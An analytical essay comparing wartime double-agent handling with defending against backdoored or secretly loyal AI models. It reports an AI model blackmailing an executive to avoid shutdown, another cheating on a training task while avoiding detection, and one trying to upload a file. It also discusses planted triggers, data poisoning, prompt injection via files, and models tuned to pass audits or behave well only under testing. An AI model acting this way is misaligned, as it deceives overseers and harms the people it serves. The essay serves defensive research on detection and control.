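Nathalie Sergueiew, a Russian-born agent whom MI5 called TREASURE, sent false reports to Germany before the Normandy landings. In May 1944 she told her case officer that her radio messages contained a secret signal, and that she had planned to leave it out so that the Germans would know she was under British control. The Independent's *Spy's love for her dog put D-Day secret at risk* says she wanted revenge for the death of her dog, which she blamed on the British. MI5 didn't believe her about the signal and waited until after the landings to dismiss her. MI5 used her radio link until the liberation of Paris, according to The National Archives' *Nathalie SERGUEIEW, alias Lily, codename TREASURE*.

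A secret signal in an agent's messages resembles a trigger because it is agreed in advance and looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know about it. But MI5 could look for the signal in outgoing messages, all of which it could read before they left Britain, while a trigger is in the model's inputs. Checking the model's outputs may catch the behaviour that a trigger causes, but it won't stop the trigger from reaching the model.

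TREASURE's signal was also an omission. An adversary could similarly train a model to behave well only while some feature typical of testing is present. A scanner that reconstructs suspicious phrases might then find nothing, because no particular phrase would trigger the bad behaviour.

MI5 changed the wording of agents' messages to disrupt hidden signals, and a defender could reword a model's inputs for the same reason. This might break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but it would do little against one that depends on the subject or the customer. Rewording can also break computer code.

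Begoum's other worry was a second channel that the agent had not disclosed. For a model, this could be any text it reads. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence using insiders at Western companies to put a secret phrase into files that a coding agent will later open. The adversary would not need a connection to the model, because the model would read the phrase while doing its job.

Even a model that nobody has sabotaged has a version of this problem. Strangers can supply input to any model that reads email or web pages. The security blog Educated Guesswork points out that an attacker who can supply input to a model can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk entirely.

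Outgoing channels are easier to restrict. A company can block network connections, as Cohere's test environment did when a Qwen model tried to upload a file. But flawed code leaves through the approved channel, because the company asked the model to write code. MI5 could have an official approve each agent's messages, but a busy customer-service model writes too many for people to check.

Another AI model could check the suspect model, but it would need vetting too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests. The classifier's other defences weakened so little that ordinary testing could have missed the tampering. A defender should therefore get the monitor from a different supplier than the suspect model's.

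### How a model could be turned back

An agent can change sides after passing every test, whereas a file of weights can't change on its own, and a checksum will confirm that it is still the same. The adversary can still regain influence by supplying an update or by getting a trigger to a model already in use.

An update changes the model's weights, so the old audit no longer covers the model. A company that keeps its own copy can decide when to accept an update and test it first, but a company that uses the supplier's servers may not know when the model has changed.

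A trigger activates a backdoor without changing the model's weights, so the original audit missed the backdoor. In the Englandspiel, by contrast, Huub Lauwers's first 17 messages came from a loyal agent, and his situation changed when the Germans caught him. Months of good work by a backdoored model may show only that nobody has used the trigger.

MI5 tried to keep its agents apart, but every copy of a backdoored model may respond to the same trigger phrase, so an adversary could use that phrase against thousands of companies. However, if one company finds the phrase, it can warn the others.

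### What model defenders have that MI5 lacked

An agent learns what his questioners know from the questions they ask. Begoum told officers not to reveal their service's knowledge to a double agent, even to impress him. A model normally keeps nothing from a test conversation once testers delete the record, so they can name every suspected principal and then start again with a fresh copy.

Testers can also change only one detail, as CrowdStrike did with the client's name. MI5 could not send SNOW back to the same meeting in Lisbon to see whether he would behave differently without CELERY. However, repeating a test exactly requires a record of the full input and of the random choices made while the model was writing. Without that record, a rare failure may not recur, as Cohere found.

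Inspection gives defenders another advantage. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Dave Banerjee compares a closely monitored model to a sleeper agent permanently attached to a brain scanner while people and machines watch for suspicious thoughts. Defenders can also stop the model from keeping private notes or talking to other models unmonitored. Banerjee expects this advantage to shrink as models become more capable, and the signs of test awareness that AISI found suggest it may already be shrinking.

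But the adversary can make copies too. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker who knows which audits to expect can keep adjusting a model until it passes them. The Abwehr could not rehearse a spy's interrogation at Camp 020 a thousand times and send only the version that had succeeded. This gives defenders a good reason to keep some tests private, even though publishing them would help other defenders.

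### What MI5 had that model defenders lack

Eddie Chapman, a British criminal whom the Germans had trained as a saboteur, parachuted into Cambridgeshire in December 1942 and gave himself up. MI5's *Eddie Chapman* says that the British were expecting him because they had broken German codes. His interrogators therefore had evidence from the German side that he had not supplied and did not know existed.

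For a model, comparable evidence would be the developer's internal messages, genuine training records or testimony from an engineer who worked on it. An intelligence agency might be able to get these, but most companies could not.

Tools that read a model's internal activity are a partial substitute. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes one from Anthropic that translates this activity into ordinary language. When the company's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translation referred to avoiding detection, but the visible answer did not reveal this. Graves calls the translation a second channel of evidence.

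A model's internal activity is valuable evidence, but it isn't independent in the way the decrypts were, because the adversary's training shaped both that activity and the model's answers.

Defenders also have no life history to examine when they assess a model. Begoum thought the most important clue to how a case would develop was the agent's original allegiance, including how long it had lasted and whether he had chosen it freely. The CIA likewise thought its chances of success were best when an agent had worked for it before working for the other side. An adversary's model would do badly by this standard because all its early training came from the adversary.

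A model's training data is the closest thing it has to a life history, but the defender usually can't see it. Microsoft's scanner can recover fragments of the data, but only those the model memorised.

Case officers could make use of an agent's motives. In half of the double agent cases that the CIA had studied by 1960, the agent said that fear or pressure was at least part of the reason he worked for the other side. The CIA's guide advised that continued pressure from the enemy could create attitudes in the agent that officers could exploit.

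Gratitude could matter more to agents than money. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* draws on interviews with an anonymous double agent who worked against East Germany, first for the Dutch security service and from 1981 for the CIA. It suggests that agents want a trusting relationship with their handlers more than a financial bargain. This is one man's account, and the Dutch service refused to let the researchers see its files.

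A defender has no similar way to win a model over, though this may matter less than it seems. Retraining changes a model's behaviour without persuasion, although the change is often incomplete. The enemy could also use an agent's motives against MI5, but nobody can frighten or bribe a file of weights. An agent's motives sometimes worked against MI5 even without the enemy's help, as TREASURE's grief did.

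### The case for AI counterintelligence

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, argues that agencies should treat trusted AI as a counterintelligence problem. Her main example is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model had access to a fictional company's email. The model found that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon, and it threatened to expose the affair. Most of the 16 models that Anthropic tested in similar situations showed some tendency to blackmail. A later Claude model almost never resorted to blackmail, but Graves thinks the institutional problem remains.

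She counts a failure as a counterintelligence problem only when the system has trusted access and some discretion, and can influence what an institution believes while its own workings remain hard to inspect. She treats a wrong answer as a problem of accuracy and a software vulnerability as a problem of cybersecurity. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "co-workers" would help draft key judgments within a couple of years. A model in that position could distort an assessment just by leaving out a report.

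Graves compares this to Kim Philby, who headed the anti-Soviet section of MI6 while spying for Moscow. Philby stole secrets and also influenced how Britain understood the Soviet Union. The comparison helps show where a model could do damage, but Philby's loyalty is a poor guide to why a model behaves badly. Graves reports that Anthropic attributes the blackmail to stories Claude had absorbed about machines resisting shutdown. That would make the blackmail an accident of training, whereas a defender with an adversary's model also has to consider that bad behavior may have been planned.

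Her practical proposals are stronger than the comparison. An AI counterintelligence officer would record which data each model had used and which reports it had influenced. If a model later proved unreliable, the agency would know which judgments to reopen. Repairing the model would not correct conclusions that officials had already accepted.

Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack shows why these records matter. In their scenario, researchers discover after nine months that a widely used coding agent was compromised. Nobody can separate its bad code from its good code, so companies and the government have to rewrite systems from scratch. Better records would narrow the search for flaws, though they would not identify every one.

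Graves also wants agencies to vet models repeatedly, as they do staff. The usual reason to recheck people is that they change. That doesn't apply to an unchanged file of weights, but there are other good reasons to recheck a model. A date that triggers a backdoor may have arrived, the model may have gained access to new tools, or researchers may have invented a better test. Agencies should recheck models after events like these as well as on a regular schedule.

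Counterintelligence also has a poor record of deciding how suspicious to be. Graves acknowledges that most anomalies would have innocent explanations. An office could repeat Angleton's mistake by treating every anomaly as a sign of betrayal, or SOE's by explaining them all away. Copies of the model would at least let officers rerun a suspicious case, which neither Angleton nor SOE could do.

### A loyalty with no trigger to find

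Joe Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that defenders can't rely on methods designed to find triggers. One such method, Neural Cleanse, calculates the smallest change to an input that would make a classifier give each possible answer. If one answer needs an unusually small change, an attacker may have built a shortcut to it. A broadly loyal model, whose behaviour depends on its assessment of each situation, has no such fixed shortcut.

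The argument is weaker for narrow loyalties such as the one Lamerton and Roger planted, because searching for the conditions that activated that loyalty still made sense. Kwon also allows for a loyalty that stays dormant until the model receives a password. A defender could look for the password, but finding it would not reveal everything the model might do afterwards.

Kwon suggests looking for signs of the loyalty itself. Testers could check whether a model treats one person or government differently from comparable ones. They could also look for internal activity associated with weighing whether to act. A broadly loyal model might weigh this often, even when it decides to do nothing, so the signs could appear before deployment. Kwon describes these methods as somewhat aspirational.

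Defenders have a more practical check on models that help build other models. For a loyalty to last, it has to pass to the model's successors, and Kwon points out that this requires influence over their training. A defender can watch that training closely or keep the suspect model out of it. Using the model's answers as cheap training data would instead give it that influence.

Kwon also expects a loyalty to need more training data than a simple backdoor, so people screening the data would have more to find. A reader objected that models already contain information about the Chinese Communist Party and its goals. The reader gave the example of a short instruction telling a model to serve the party whenever someone unexpectedly mentions bluebells. Kwon agreed that the model wouldn't need that information added, but maintained that training it to pursue the party's interests reliably would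 be harder.

The available evidence supports Kwon, at least for one narrow loyalty, since Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples to plant it than to plant a simple backdoor. But the difference hardly matters if the adversary ran the original training, because it could use as many examples as it liked and the defender would never see them. Kwon thinks detection is harder when defenders lack the data, though he is somewhat encouraged by *Phantom Transfer*, where directly questioning the trained model worked better than screening the data. Questioning worked less well when the planted behaviour had a trigger.

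### Do Banerjee's five reasons survive?

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. He is mainly concerned with someone tampering with a model inside an American AI company. If an adversary instead controlled all of the original training, only his argument that there are few possible principals would remain strong. Two of his other reasons would hold in part, and two would mostly fail.

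Banerjee suggests that a defender could reproduce an attacker's method of planting a loyalty and learn what traces it leaves. He calls this a weak claim, and it depends on the defender having at least as much skill and computing power as the attacker. A company that downloads a model with trillions of weights usually has much less of both, and it doesn't know which method to reproduce. Research on small test models is a limited version of the same idea.

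He adds that attackers need a way to test whether the loyalty works, and defenders might discover that test. For a broad loyalty, the test might consist of realistic situations that a defender could also think of. But defenders have little hope of discovering the test for a backdoor that responds only to a digital signature, because the attacker can use a secret key that nobody else has.

Monitoring the attacker's instructions doesn't help when the attacker is the model's original developer. Banerjee expects future attackers to ask automated AI researchers to plant loyalties for them, which would leave incriminating messages in the company's chat logs. But a hostile developer keeps its own logs, so the defender can monitor only the people who retrain the model for it.

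Comparing models from different developers still helps if their origins are separate. Banerjee proposes having several models work on the same problem and check one another, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of containing a loyalty to the same government. If those chances are independent, the chance that both models are compromised is 1 in 10,000. If that government gave both developers the same order, the chance could be closer to 1 in 100.

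According to War on the Rocks, a law requires all Chinese AI companies to assist the state's intelligence work. This is a reason not to treat two Chinese models as independent, though it doesn't show that any company has planted a loyalty. Two products with different names might also both descend from Qwen. The best check would come from a model with a different origin and a developer in another country, but it could still miss a subtle flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake.

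Catching an attacker once also helps less when the attacker is the model's developer. An AI company can dismiss an employee who plants a loyalty, then retrain the model without that person, though Banerjee concedes that state attackers are harder to remove and prosecute. A customer can't make a foreign developer repeat its training honestly, but it can stop buying the developer's products, and the prospect of losing many customers might deter an attack.

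Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an audit had a 20% chance of exposing a loyalty, and investigators could then prove intent half the time. The attacker would face a 10% risk of punishment, so the penalty would have to be more than ten times the expected gain to deter the attack. In practice, intent is hard to prove. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* warns that accidental loyalties could provide cover for deliberate ones. Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, for example, can have an innocent-sounding explanation.

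The small number of possible principals helps more when the defender knows who trained the model. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority principals, or perhaps 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone at AI companies with access to training. Someone testing a model from a hostile state can first test for loyalty to that state's government. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that having a specific principal to look for gives defenders an advantage they lack against accidental misalignment.

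*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* proposes impersonating the principal. A loyal model may need a way to recognise whose instructions to follow, so testers could try to convince it that the principal is speaking and see what it does. The Germans used a similar trick when Dutch policemen posed as resistance members to question newly landed agents. The test would fail if the model required a password or digital signature that the testers didn't have, and a model acting on a fixed goal might never need to hear from its principal.

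Knowing the likely principal also makes test results harder to interpret. Many Chinese models openly favour the Chinese government's positions, so a test for loyalty to Beijing may detect this known bias whether or not the model also has a hidden loyalty. Testers would need to look for covert help, such as writing worse code for the government's opponents, but even that might be a side effect of political training. A model with a simple backdoor could pass all these tests, because the backdoor can serve a government without the model containing any information about whom it serves.
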